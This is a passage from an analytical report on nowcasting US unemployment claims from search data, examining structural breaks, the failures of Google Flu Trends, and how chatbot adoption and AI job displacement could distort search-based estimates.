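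This split assumes that the slope changed, but a fixed curve could produce the same numbers. Suppose claims had always followed 0.15x + 0.0425x², where x is searches and both are measured in standard deviations from normal. At x = 20 this gives 3 + 17 = 20. Between −1 and 1, the curve differs from the old straight line by at most 0.0425 standard deviations, or about 2,100 claims, which is too little to notice in the usual weekly noise. In that case the relation would never have changed, and the model would have failed only because it extended a straight line far beyond its data.

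The first week of the shock is not enough to tell whether the slope changed or the relation is a curve. If searches then settle at one standard deviation above normal, the changed slope implies that claims are 1.0 standard deviations above normal, while the curve implies 0.19. A straight line refitted to the shock would therefore be about right if the slope changed, but about five times too high if the relation is a curve. Borup and colleagues' neural networks, which can fit curves, beat their lasso in the spring of 2020. This is weak support for a curve, because the networks also gave searches more weight before the shock.

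### Refitting works fast after large shocks and slowly after small ones

A model like PRISM refits its coefficients every week, so it should correct an outdated slope by itself. How long this takes depends mostly on the size of the shock. Without the constant and the penalty, the fitted slope is an average of the old and new slopes:

fitted slope = (W₀ × S₀ × 0.15 + W₁ × S₁ × 1.0) / (W₀ × S₀ + W₁ × S₁)

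W₀ and W₁ are the shares of PRISM's discount weights that fall on the weeks before and after the change. S₀ and S₁ are the averages of the squared search index over those weeks, with the index measured in standard deviations from its mean before the change. S₀ is therefore 1. S₁ is 400 if searches are 20 standard deviations above that mean, and 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 if they shift up by half a standard deviation and otherwise vary as usual.

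The newest four weeks have about 6.5% of the weight. After a large shock, they contribute 0.065 × 400 = 26 to the average, while all the older weeks together contribute 0.935, so the fitted slope almost entirely reflects the new relation. After a small shift, the newest four weeks contribute only 0.081. The table applies the formula to other dates.

| Weeks since the change | Fitted slope, searches up 20 standard deviations | Fitted slope, searches up half a standard deviation |
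|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Adding a constant would lower these figures by at most 0.03. The true slope has changed from 0.15 to 1.0 in both columns. One week is enough to detect the change after the large shock, but a year is not quite enough after the small shock.

Gradual AI displacement would look like the case in the right-hand column. In this example, half a standard deviation is 25,000 extra claims a week. A model that relied on searches alone would predict only about 5,400 of them after four weeks and about 17,600 after a year. A full model, which also uses past claims, would do better because those claims soon include the extra 25,000. But once past claims explain the rise, a larger search coefficient improves the fit very little, so the coefficient may stay too small.

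The regression responds quickly to large shocks but is slow to recover from them. A week at 20 standard deviations counts as much as 400 ordinary weeks, and a discount of 1.5% a week reduces that weight only slowly. If the true slope went back to 0.15 after four extreme weeks, the fitted slope would still be 0.94 a year later and 0.77 just before those weeks left the three-year window. If a news story pushed searches up by 20 standard deviations for one week and nobody filed an extra claim, the fitted slope would fall from 0.15 to 0.02 and still be only 0.04 a year later. A forecaster can remove such weeks by hand, as the Dallas Fed did with the Texas fraud, but has to recognise them first.

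### Penalties, selected terms and intervals also go out of date

After a small change, the penalty still reflects the old conditions. In the example, the model reaches a slope of 0.22 four weeks after a small change, and a penalty of 0.10 cuts this to about 0.12. The same penalty hardly affects the slope of 0.97 that the model reaches after a large change. Cross-validation could choose a lower penalty, but 152 of the 156 weeks still follow the old relation four weeks after the change. After a large shock, a few extreme weeks determine the penalty instead, because a single error of 19 standard deviations adds 361 to the sum of squared errors, while 155 ordinary weeks with errors of about 1 each add about 155 in total.

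The lasso's arbitrary choice among similar search terms can also begin to matter when relations change. Searches for "unemployment office" and "file for unemployment" rose by very different amounts in March 2020, so a model's forecast would have depended heavily on which of the two terms the lasso had kept.

By contrast, Yousuf and Ng (2019) point out in *Boosting High Dimensional Predictive Regressions with Time Varying Parameters* that a model with many predictors is more robust when one of them stops working, because the others still carry information. This is a good reason to use 25 terms instead of one. But having many terms helps much less if they all stop working together, which is a real danger when 24 of the 25 contain the word "unemployment".

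Prediction intervals give little warning of a small change in the relation. Yi and colleagues report that PRISM's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 97.1% of weeks from 2017 to 2019. Suppose the typical error is 10,000 claims, so the interval extends 19,600 either way, and the relation then changes so that nowcasts are 10,000 too low on average. If errors are normally distributed, the interval still contains the official figure in about 83% of weeks. Over the next year, the larger errors widen the interval to about 27,700 either way, and coverage recovers to 96%, although the nowcasts are as biased as before. The direction of the errors is a better warning sign, because the official figure would exceed the nowcast in about 84% of weeks instead of about half.

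### Shorter windows

The obvious repair is to discard the weeks before the change. This removes the bias caused by data that follow the old relation, but it leaves fewer weeks for estimating the new one, so the variance of the estimate rises. Even a forecaster who knows the exact date of the change faces this trade-off.

A simple case shows how severe it is. Take one search term, a window of 156 equally weighted weeks, and noise in claims with a standard deviation of 1. If n weeks have passed since the change, an estimate from those weeks alone has a variance of 1/n. An estimate from all 156 weeks has a variance of only 1/156, but its bias is the change in slope times (156 − n)/156. Discarding the old weeks gives a more accurate slope only if

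change in slope > √(156 / (n × (156 − n)))

| Weeks since the change | Smallest change in slope that justifies discarding older weeks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.30 |
| 26 | 0.21 |
| 52 | 0.17 |
| 78 | 0.16 |

If the slope changes from 0.15 to 1.0, discarding the old data is justified after two weeks. If it only doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30, discarding the old data is never justified, because the change of 0.15 is too small to meet the threshold, which never falls below 0.16. Each additional predictor makes a fresh start less accurate, because more coefficients have to be estimated from the same few weeks of data. This is probably why PRISM did worse with a two-year window than with a three-year one.

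### Letting the data choose the window

Yousuf and Ng tested a more flexible approach based on boosting, which builds a regression in many small steps. Each step adds a little of whichever predictor best explains the remaining error, and stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. One version chooses how much recent data to use by checking which window would have forecast the latest observations best. The other also lets each coefficient follow a straight line over time within the window.

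They simulated 200 observations with 303 candidate predictors, of which only five mattered, and forecast the last observation. In the runs with a sudden break, four coefficients switched from 0.5 to −0.5. The table gives the average squared error over 1,000 runs, divided by that of a boosting model with fixed coefficients fitted to all the data. These squared-error ratios make differences look larger than the relative errors used elsewhere do.

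| What changes | Fixed window of 40 observations | Window chosen from the data | Coefficients on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.92 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Sudden break, 150 observations before the end | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sudden break, 100 before the end | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Sudden break, 50 before the end | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Small random drift in the coefficients | 1.62 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
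| Only the size of the noise | 1.42 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The fixed window is a poor choice because it nearly doubles the squared error when nothing changes and clearly helps only if the break is large and fairly recent. Choosing the window from the data raises the squared error by just 5% when nothing changes. This method did less well after the most recent break, probably because the shortest window allowed was 30% of the sample, or 60 observations, which still included some from before the break.

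The row for small random drift is the closest to gradual AI displacement, and even the best method reduces squared error by only 10% in that row. Favouring recent data can also increase error in volatile periods. In the last row, where the noise increased but the coefficients stayed the same, every method that favoured recent data did worse than the model that used all the data.

Yousuf and Ng also forecast eight US economic series, including the unemployment rate, from 1971 to 2018. Their best version first compressed 122 other monthly series into eight common factors, which left far fewer coefficients to estimate. When it forecast the unemployment rate 12 months ahead, its squared error from 2007 to 2018 was 0.66 times that of an autoregressive model. The ratio was 0.82 for the same method with fixed coefficients. Over the whole period, the two ratios were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.62.

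These gains may not carry over to nowcasts of claims, which look ahead by only a few days. The gains grew with the forecast horizon and were small for most series one month ahead. Adding time-varying coefficients to the simplest model, an autoregression, also raised the squared error of its 12-month unemployment forecasts by 10%.

### Intercept correction

An intercept correction adds the average of the last few errors to the next forecast without changing the coefficients. If the nowcasts of the past four weeks were too low by 20,000 claims on average, the forecaster adds 20,000 to this week's nowcast.

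Correcting for bias with an average of four errors adds the noise in that average, which raises the typical error by about 12% if there was no bias to correct. With PRISM's typical error of 13,900 claims in 2017–2019, the correction helps only if the bias is larger than about 7,000 claims a week. In the example of gradual displacement, a model that relied on searches alone was too low by about 19,600 claims after four weeks. With the same noise, correcting a steady bias of that size would cut the typical error from about 24,000 to 15,500.

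For a steady shift, this repair probably gives the most benefit for the effort, since it needs no new model and starts working within weeks. PRISM already gets part of the benefit from its past claims. After a sudden shock, the correction can overshoot because the slope is still wrong. Suppose the model with a slope of 0.05 misses by 19 standard deviations in the first week, and the forecaster adds 19 to the next forecast. If searches stay at 20, the forecast is right. If searches and true claims both fall to 10, the corrected forecast is 0.5 + 19 = 19.5, nearly twice the true value.

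Intercept correction moves the estimate to the level of recent official counts but adds no new information about searches, so any early warning still has to come from the search coefficients.

### Regressions that look for the change

Several methods build the change into the lasso, so that one fit selects the predictors and finds the date. The simplest allows a single change. Lee, Seo and Shin (2014), in *The Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression with a Possible Change-Point*, fit

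y(t) = Σ βᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σ δᵢ xᵢ(t) × [1 if t is before the change, otherwise 0]

Each predictor now has two coefficients, βᵢ and δᵢ. Its effect is βᵢ + δᵢ before the change and βᵢ after it. The method fits a lasso for each possible change date and keeps the date with the lowest sum of squared error and penalty. The penalty also applies to the δs, so it can set them all to zero, which means that the relation did not change. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to test for a change beforehand.

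Lee and colleagues prove that allowing for a change adds little error when there is none, and their simulations with 50 to 400 predictors agree. But every simulated change came between 30% and 50% of the way through the data, so at least half of the observations came after it. The search also covered only the middle 70% of possible dates. Applied to PRISM's window, the same rule would exclude the newest 15%, or about 23 weeks, so a nowcaster who used it could not find a change until more than five months after it happened.

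Callot and Kristensen (2014), in *Vector Autoregressions with Parsimoniously Time Varying Parameters*, let every coefficient change in every period. The lasso penalises the changes, so most of them come out as exactly zero. They tested this in 10,000 runs for each size of break. Each run had 100 observations, one predictor, a single break in the middle, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32.

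| Change in the coefficient | Change divided by the noise | Runs that found the break at the right date | False breaks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | under 2% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 79% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 32 | 99% | 2.9 |

The scoring is strict, since a break placed one observation too early counts as both a miss and a false break. Still, with a change of 0.1, the lasso found no break at all in at least two-thirds of runs. In the claims example, the slope changes by 0.85 and the noise is about 1, so the change falls between the two smaller sizes in the table. The example is also generous, because the slope becomes almost seven times as large.

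Missing a small break does little harm to the estimates. In these simulations, prediction error was lowest for the smallest break. A forecaster who wants only an accurate number for Thursday can therefore ignore small changes, but someone who wants to know whether AI has begun to alter the relation between searching and job loss can't, because those changes are what they are looking for.

Callot and Kristensen's method also cannot detect recent changes. With r predictors, it has to assume that no change occurred in roughly the last r observations. For PRISM's 129 predictors and 156 weeks, it could find changes only in the first 27 weeks of the window, more than two years before the window ends. Using the 25 search terms alone would shorten the period in which it cannot detect changes to about half a year.

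The fused lasso puts one penalty on the size of the coefficients and another on their changes from week to week. It minimises

Σ [y(t) − Σ βᵢ(t) xᵢ(t)]² + λ₁ Σ |βᵢ(t)| + λ₂ Σ |βᵢ(t) − βᵢ(t−1)|

The first penalty removes irrelevant search terms, and the second keeps each coefficient constant for long stretches with occasional jumps. For PRISM, the number of coefficients would be 129 × 156, or 20,124.

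Milfont and Veiga (2025), in *Structural breaks detection and variable selection in dynamic linear regression*, make the problem smaller by solving it in steps. Their iterative version first looks for the dates at which each coefficient changes, then uses a single coefficient for all the weeks between two changes, and finally selects the relevant predictors. On simulated data with 20 to 40 candidate predictors and four successive regimes, it took about a tenth of the computing time of a standard version. The table gives the average bias of the estimated coefficients, so lower is better.

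| Relevant predictors | Observations per regime | Iterative version | Standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.10–0.13 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.09–0.12 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.20–0.22 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.14–0.17 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.45–0.54 | 0.35–0.37 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.23–0.27 |

The iterative version is better when few predictors matter and worse when many do, presumably because a wrong date in the first step affects the later steps. PRISM kept an average of 6.2 search terms as well as some past claims, so it falls in the range where neither version has a clear advantage. Thirty observations per regime would also mean waiting for seven months of weekly data after the change, which is acceptable for historical research on the labour market but too slow for nowcasting.

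### Testing for a break or a forecast breakdown

A forecaster can also leave the model as it is and test whether it still works. *Simultaneous Change Point Detection and Identification for High Dimensional Linear Models* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2024) presents a test for regressions with more predictors than observations. For each possible change date, the test estimates the coefficients before and after, corrects them for the lasso's shrinkage, and records the largest difference. It then compares that difference with those that would arise by chance. The forecaster can restrict the test to a group of predictors, such as the filing searches.

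The strength of the signal depends on the date as well as on the size of the change. It is proportional to

f × (1 − f) × change in coefficient / noise

where f is the fraction of the data from before the change. The product f × (1 − f) is 0.25 for a change in the middle of a 156-week window, 0.07 for one 12 weeks before the end and 0.025 for one four weeks before the end. A four-week-old change therefore has to be ten times as large as one in the middle to give an equally strong signal.

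Methods for detecting changes can also give false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on simulated data that contained no change. One rival method, based on a variant of the lasso, gave false alarms in 39% to 80% of runs, while another gave none. The better version of their own test gave them in about 3% to 5% of runs, at a nominal rate of 5%. These simulations used independent observations, but claims and searches are both strongly correlated from one week to the next, so the rate on real data could be higher.

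Older tests, for models with few predictors, also have problems. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe simulations in which one common test became less likely to detect a change as the change grew, because a large change that the model ignores can look like noise. They also report that the standard confidence intervals for the date of a change are too narrow when the change is small. If the model includes past values of the target, as PRISM does with 52 of them, a more accurate method can give an interval as long as the whole sample, even for a large change.

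Tests for forecast breakdown check whether the forecasts have become worse, without examining the coefficients. A simple version averages the latest errors and checks whether the result is too far from zero to be chance. With independent errors of 13,900 claims, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a 50% chance of detecting a steady bias of about 6,600 claims a week after 12 weeks, or about 3,200 after a year. A test based on squared errors is less sensitive to a steady bias, but it can also detect errors that grow in both directions. Anyone who repeats either test every Thursday needs a stricter threshold, because otherwise one test in 20 would raise a false alarm.

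Of these methods, a running check on the average error is probably the most practical for a slow change, because it uses a single number that can be updated as soon as each official count is published. It cannot identify the cause, because a wave of AI layoffs, a fraud in Texas and an unannounced update to Google Trends could all produce the same run of errors. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need other evidence, such as claims by state or a fresh download of the search data for earlier weeks.

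## When people change what they search for, or stop using search engines

Predicting unemployment claims from search data means assuming that a steady proportion of the people who search for "unemployment" have just lost a job. That proportion can change when news prompts people with secure jobs to search, or when people ask chatbots instead of using a search engine.

### Filing searches and news-driven searches

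People about to claim and people following the news can both search for "unemployment benefits", and Google publishes only a combined index. Suppose the index is 100 in a normal week, with 60 points from people about to file and 40 from people following the news. If twice as many people file, the index rises to 160, and a model in which claims are proportional to searches would predict a 60% rise in claims when they had doubled. If the news audience doubles instead, the index rises to 140, and the model would predict a 40% rise when claims hadn't changed.

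The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment* (2020) tried to measure how much the mixture matters. It used weekly unemployment claims in 42 metropolitan areas of New York, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington from mid-March to the end of May 2020. When an area's searches were 1% above their average, its claims were 0.91% above theirs. That figure fell to 0.37% when the economists controlled for everything that changed across a whole state in a given week, including benefit rules and the news about them.

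News and policy probably produced some of the original correlation, but the drop after adjustment overstates their share. The adjustment also removes layoffs that hit a whole state at once, which filing searches should pick up, and sampling noise in the index for a small area pulls the estimate towards zero. A third comparison is more discouraging for anyone hoping to map job losses, because within a state in a given week, areas with more searches did not detectably have more claims.

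Some people who search for unemployment benefits do file a claim, but for a benefit that the predicted series leaves out. The Chicago Fed's *Another Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment Insurance* (2020) found that a 1% rise in searches in a Californian metropolitan area went with 0.90% more claims in the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, but 0.45% more in early 2020. It attributes most of the difference to claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Adding those claims to state-level data cut the average error for California from 0.31 to 0.23 log points, or from roughly 36% to 26%.

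This explanation is only partly convincing. Across all states, the estimate was already 1.00 without the pandemic claims and rose only to 1.04 with them. The low Californian figure also rests on four months of data, so it may reflect the small sample more than a change in behaviour.

### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented case of a search model failing because people changed how they searched. From 2008 it estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the equation:

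logit(P) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(Q)

P is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that match a list of flu queries, and logit(P) is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). The list enters the model as a single predictor, so no query has its own coefficient.

To make the list, Google's engineers tested how well each of 50 million common queries, on its own, fit CDC data from nine regions. They ranked the queries by fit and added them to Q from the top down. The fit on held-out data was best with 45 queries and dropped sharply after they added the 81st, "oscar nominations". Of the 55 queries that ranked just below the chosen ones, 19 were unrelated to flu. Some were about high school basketball, which is played in the same months as flu season.

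At first the model's estimates tracked the CDC figures closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 over 42 weeks of new data. But Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search for the same things as sick people and push the estimates too high.

### The missed pandemic and the exaggerated season

Flu Trends first failed by underestimating flu, when it barely detected H1N1, a new virus that reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In the winter of 2012–13, a revised version overestimated flu, the error that Ginsberg and colleagues had feared. The table uses national figures from *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). The excess is the sum of the weekly percentages above the normal seasonal level.

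| Outbreak | Peak, CDC | Peak, Flu Trends | Excess, CDC | Excess, Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 27.3 | 73.2 |

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, trace the 2009 failure to the list of queries. Nearly half of the search volume for these queries concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. People searched for these complications less in 2009 than expected given the number of flu patients, perhaps partly because the outbreak began in spring. Google Flu Trends estimates had a correlation of only 0.29 with CDC data over the first wave, even after the researchers left out two weeks of intense media attention.

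Google rebuilt the list that September with about 160 queries, most of them containing the word "flu". The new version had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, which Google had used to fit it. Many people were searching for "swine flu", but it stayed off the list because it had not tracked flu in earlier seasons. A model of unemployment claims would leave out "AI took my job" for the same reason.

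Google's engineers blamed the 2012–13 error on news coverage. Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain in *Google Disease Trends* that Flu Trends already had "spike detectors" to remove sudden jumps in a query's volume. These were designed for news-driven spikes, which usually last three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searching lasted all season, so the detectors missed it.

The engineers also checked whether other methods would have coped. Averaging their figures over the five weeks from 23 December 2012 gives the following.

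| Model | Average estimate | Above the CDC figure of 4.8% by |
|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends as it ran | 9.3% | 96% |
| Same model, refitted to 2003–2012 | 7.2% | 51% |
| Lasso | 6.6% | 39% |
| BSTS | 5.7% | 19% |
| Elastic net | 5.6% | 17% |

Penalised regression helped a good deal, probably because it gives each query its own coefficient and can drop the worst queries. But every model's estimates were still too high, and Google ran this comparison already knowing how the season had turned out. Switching from the lasso to the elastic net would not protect a model of unemployment claims from a long spell of alarming news either.

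### Was it the news?

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that news coverage was the main cause. They think coverage in 2012–13 probably did not exceed that of bird flu in 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009, when the revised model was fairly accurate. But Google had fitted that model to data from 2003 to September 2009, which include bird flu and the first wave of swine flu, so its accuracy in those periods is weaker evidence than it seems.

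Their other argument is harder to answer. Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, when there was little flu and well before the heavy coverage.

"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that Google's own changes to its search engine were a likely cause of Google Flu Trends' overestimates. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". These suggestions could lead users to make searches they might not otherwise have made. Similarly, if Google suggested "how to file for unemployment" under every search for "laid off", an unemployment index based on those searches would rise. Google never published the list of queries its flu model used, so nobody outside the company could confirm whether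 the changes caused the errors.

Whatever the cause, Flu Trends should have detected its persistent overestimates. Its errors were strongly correlated from one week to the next, but the model did not use recent CDC figures. For 2013–14, Google dampened search spikes driven by media coverage and switched to the elastic net, but the estimates were still about 30% too high at the peak. Over 30 weeks, Flu Trends missed by an average of 0.211 percentage points, compared with 0.233 for a model using only past CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined both sources and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors missed by 0.085. Thirty weeks were too few for that national difference to be statistically significant, but the difference across regions was significant.

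### ARGO and weekly correction

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents a model designed to address these criticisms. ARGO gives each search term its own coefficient, adds the past year's CDC figures, and uses a lasso to refit the whole model each week on the latest two years of data. PRISM applies much the same design to unemployment claims. Errors in the table are relative to the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure.

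| Model | 2009 pandemic | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2014–15 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.773 | 3.023 | 4.451 | 0.700 | 2.216 |
| Three past CDC figures | 0.813 | 1.051 | 1.191 | 0.928 | 0.957 |
| Flu Trends and three past CDC figures | 0.580 | 1.382 | 1.279 | 0.906 | 0.912 |
| ARGO | 0.640 | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.438 | 0.608 |

The 2009 column overstates the accuracy of Flu Trends because it uses the version that Google had refitted to part of that outbreak. In 2012–13, adding past CDC figures to Flu Trends removed most of its error, but the result was still less accurate than repeating the previous week's figure. ARGO did much better. Its separate coefficients are a likely reason, although it also used a longer history of flu than the simpler models.

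ARGO also had both kinds of failure. It underestimated flu when the pandemic began, then gave more weight to searches and less to past figures the following week. When searching surged in 2012–13, its timing of the peak was off by one week, while that of Flu Trends was off by about four. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applies ARGO in eight Latin American countries, also uses past official figures to dampen spikes that news may have caused.

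Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change in the search engine, or in how it displays health information, would affect ARGO's accuracy, though they expect the model to correct itself quickly. That expectation seems right for flu, where a new official figure arrives every week. It is also right for a nowcast of total claims after a large shock. But ARGO can correct for misleading searches only by comparing the search data with the quantity it is meant to measure. No weekly count of jobs lost to AI exists, so a model of AI displacement could go on making the error of 2012–13 indefinitely.

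### Hurricanes as a test of the link

One way to deal with news-driven searches is to estimate the relation between searches and unemployment claims when such searches are rare. Aaronson, Brave and colleagues (2022) used hurricanes to do this in *Forecasting unemployment insurance claims in realtime with Google Trends*. A recession generates months of news coverage, which prompts people to search whether or not they have lost their jobs. After a hurricane, people in the affected state who search for unemployment are more likely to be out of work and looking up how to claim.

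Their model compares the affected state with the whole country:

ln(state claims / US claims) = a + β × ln(state index / US index)

The constant a differs between hurricanes, and β is the elasticity, the percentage rise in claims associated with a 1% rise in searches. Dividing by the national figures removes seasonal swings and anything else that affects all states equally. The first version of the study covered seven hurricanes from 2005 to 2017, with six months of data on either side of each landfall. It estimated an elasticity of 1.16 (standard error 0.20). Leaving out one hurricane at a time gave estimates between 0.98 and 1.24, so no single storm produced the result.

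The economists then applied this elasticity to the searches of March 2020. It implied 2.9 million claims for the week ending 21 March, matching the official count to one decimal place, and 5.0 million for the following week, when the count was 5.8 million. Every model in Larson and Sinclair's test missed that first jump badly. The economists published their results in April, after both counts were out. The precise match was also partly luck, since the 95% interval for the first week ran from 1.0 to 4.6 million. Still, they had estimated the elasticity entirely from hurricanes, and if news-driven searches had dominated the index that week, the forecast should have been far too high.

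The pandemic might have permanently changed the relation between searches and unemployment claims. Millions of people learned how to file, and some might have gone straight to their state's website the next time instead of searching. The Chicago Fed's *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023) tested this with Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida on 28 September 2022. The elasticity was about 1, well within the range for Hurricanes Katrina, Sandy and Harvey.

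This is good evidence that the link between searching and claiming can survive a very large shock. It covers only one storm, and the post gives no margin of error, but a major break would probably have been visible. The post also describes a period in which searches may have been a better guide than claims. From October 2022, fraudulent claims in Massachusetts inflated the national count, so claims rose noticeably more than searches before gradually coming back towards them.

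The Hurricane Ian result is much weaker evidence about job losses from AI. A hurricane has a date and a place, and people who lose work because of it know that they can file for unemployment benefits. AI may reduce jobs slowly and everywhere at once, which would leave no unaffected region for comparison. News about AI also keeps prompting worried workers to search Google.

The design also cannot detect a change in searching that happens equally everywhere. Suppose people throughout the country take a fifth of their filing questions to a chatbot. For simplicity, suppose also that the index counts only filing searches and that all other searching stays the same. The indices for Florida and the United States both fall by 20%, so their ratio does not change and the estimated elasticity is still 1. But a forecaster who applied that elasticity to the national index would predict 20% fewer claims.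 Repeating the test with a new hurricane could therefore give the same reassuring result as Ian even if the national nowcast was badly wrong.

### From search engines to chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Hurricane Ian. It added live web search for paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, for free users with an account on 16 December and for everyone else on 5 February 2025, according to PPC Land. Households did not choose these dates, so comparing their searches before and after each one gives better evidence than comparing people who like chatbots with people who don't.

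*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) made that comparison using desktop browsing records from a panel of 45,386 US households. Households that gained access made 3.14 fewer searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo, a fall of 9.4% from an average of 33.51, Search Engine Journal reports. The fall reached 17.0% after 20 weeks. The control group for this estimate had not used ChatGPT before. In a comparison of two groups that both already used AI chatbots, the fall averaged 4.9% and reached 8.2% after 20 weeks. These smaller numbers are probably closer to the effect of AI search itself, because people who adopt a chatbot may be changing their habits in other ways too.

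The effect on total searches was still small when the data ended in July 2025. The share of households visiting ChatGPT in a month had risen from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%, while the share visiting Google stayed near 49%. If the ChatGPT households searched about as much as others, a fall of 9.4% to 17% in their searches would have removed only about 0.7% to 1.3% of all desktop searches. The figures leave out phones and are more than a year old.

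Other evidence suggests that people use chatbots alongside search engines, not in place of them. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing records from 2019 to 2024, and the slides of the same title (2026) report that people who took up chatbots kept using search engines and went on to visit more websites. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT could search the web, so this finding doesn't contradict the later falls. The Measure Protocol's *Google and ChatGPT Search Insights* (2026) finds that active ChatGPT users also search Google more. But people who look things up a lot will tend to use both, so this correlation is weak evidence of what happens when someone starts using a chatbot.

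### Which searches move

The Google Trends index is a share of all searches, so a fall in searching changes it only if filing searches fall by more or less than the rest. If households' total searches fall by 9.4% but their filing searches stay the same, the filing share rises by about 10%, with no extra job losses. If their filing searches instead fall by a quarter, the share falls by about 17%.

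The browsing records suggest that people move their questions to chatbots before their other searches. Search Engine Journal reports that searches for information fell most in the ChatGPT study, while searches for shopping or entertainment barely changed. Visits from search engines to academic research sites fell by 32.8%, and those to reference sites by 26.5%. UCLA Anderson Review describes a separate study in which people who adopted chatbots took their questions there but kept using Google for "navigational" searches, meaning searches to reach a particular website.

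In contrast to the browsing study, the marketing agency Fractl found that general informational searches had fallen least, by 19%, according to PPC Land. Fractl's keyword totals cannot show how a household's searches change after it gains access to a chatbot, so the browsing study deserves more weight.

If questions do move to chatbots first, the search terms in a claims model will be affected unevenly. A chatbot can fully answer "how to file for unemployment", but people who search for a state's unemployment office are often trying to reach its website, which claimants still need. In Borup and colleagues' model, the phrases about how to file became more prominent once the data included the pandemic, so the terms that worked best in 2020 may be among the first to weaken. A forecaster could check for this by comparing searches for the question phrases with searches for the names of state offices,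 to see whether the former were falling relative to the latter.

Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, could reduce filing searches even if weekly claims stay the same and nobody leaves Google. Fortune (2025) reports that these summaries appear far more often on longer, more natural-sounding queries. A search for "what do I do if I get laid off" can still count towards the index, but the summary may answer the two or three questions the person would have searched for next. This is an inference from how the summaries work, and the size of the effect is unknown.

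### If exposed workers switch first

The examples so far assume that everyone who loses a job is equally likely to switch to a chatbot, but workers in occupations with high AI exposure are probably more likely to. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Workers in highly exposed occupations, such as programmers and customer-support staff, will often have used a chatbot at work before they lose their jobs, so they may well ask it about unemployment benefits too.

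If so, the error in the search data would grow as AI displaces more workers. In this invented example, everyone who loses a job files a claim, and at first each of them searches once for how to file.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from exposed occupations | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Claims from other occupations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filing searches per exposed claimant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total claims | 120,000 | 140,000 |
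| Total filing searches | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI have doubled, but the number of searches about how to file hasn't changed. A model that used only search data would estimate no change in the labour market.

Refitting the model to the official count only partly solves this. With 120,000 searches now corresponding to 140,000 claims, the refitted model would multiply searches by 1.17. Suppose an ordinary downturn then put another 50,000 people from other occupations out of work. Searches would rise to 170,000 and the model would estimate about 198,000 claims, when the true number was 190,000. The right multiplier depends on who is losing their job, so no single one works for both groups. Comparing the estimate with official claims would at least show the error in the total, but not that half of the claims from exposed occupations were missing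 from the search data.

An error that rises with AI displacement always lowers the estimate, and lowers it most in the places and occupations where AI is eliminating the most jobs. A comparison of states could then reverse their true order, with the most affected states showing the smallest rise in searches. Random noise in the index does less damage, because it makes some estimates too high and others too low.

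All of this is inference, and the error could have the opposite sign. If heavy chatbot users also search Google more, as in Measure Protocol's data, job losses in exposed occupations could produce more searches per claim than other job losses. The direct test would compare the browsing of people who lost jobs in exposed and less exposed occupations. An easier test would check whether searches per claim have fallen further since 2024 in states with many exposed jobs, although differences in fraud and benefit rules between states could easily hide a small effect.

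## Whether AI displacement would show up in unemployment claims

Even a search index that tracked unemployment claims perfectly could reveal job losses from AI only if those losses led people to file claims. There is no sign of this in the national count. Since the start of 2022, the four-week average peaked at 250,750 in June 2023 and had fallen to 194,000 by 28 November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*). Weekly claims had not topped 230,000 in 2026, according to ABC News. The latest weekly figure of 181,000 may be unreliable because seasonal adjustment is noisy around Thanksgiving, but claims had stayed near 200,000 since mid-September.

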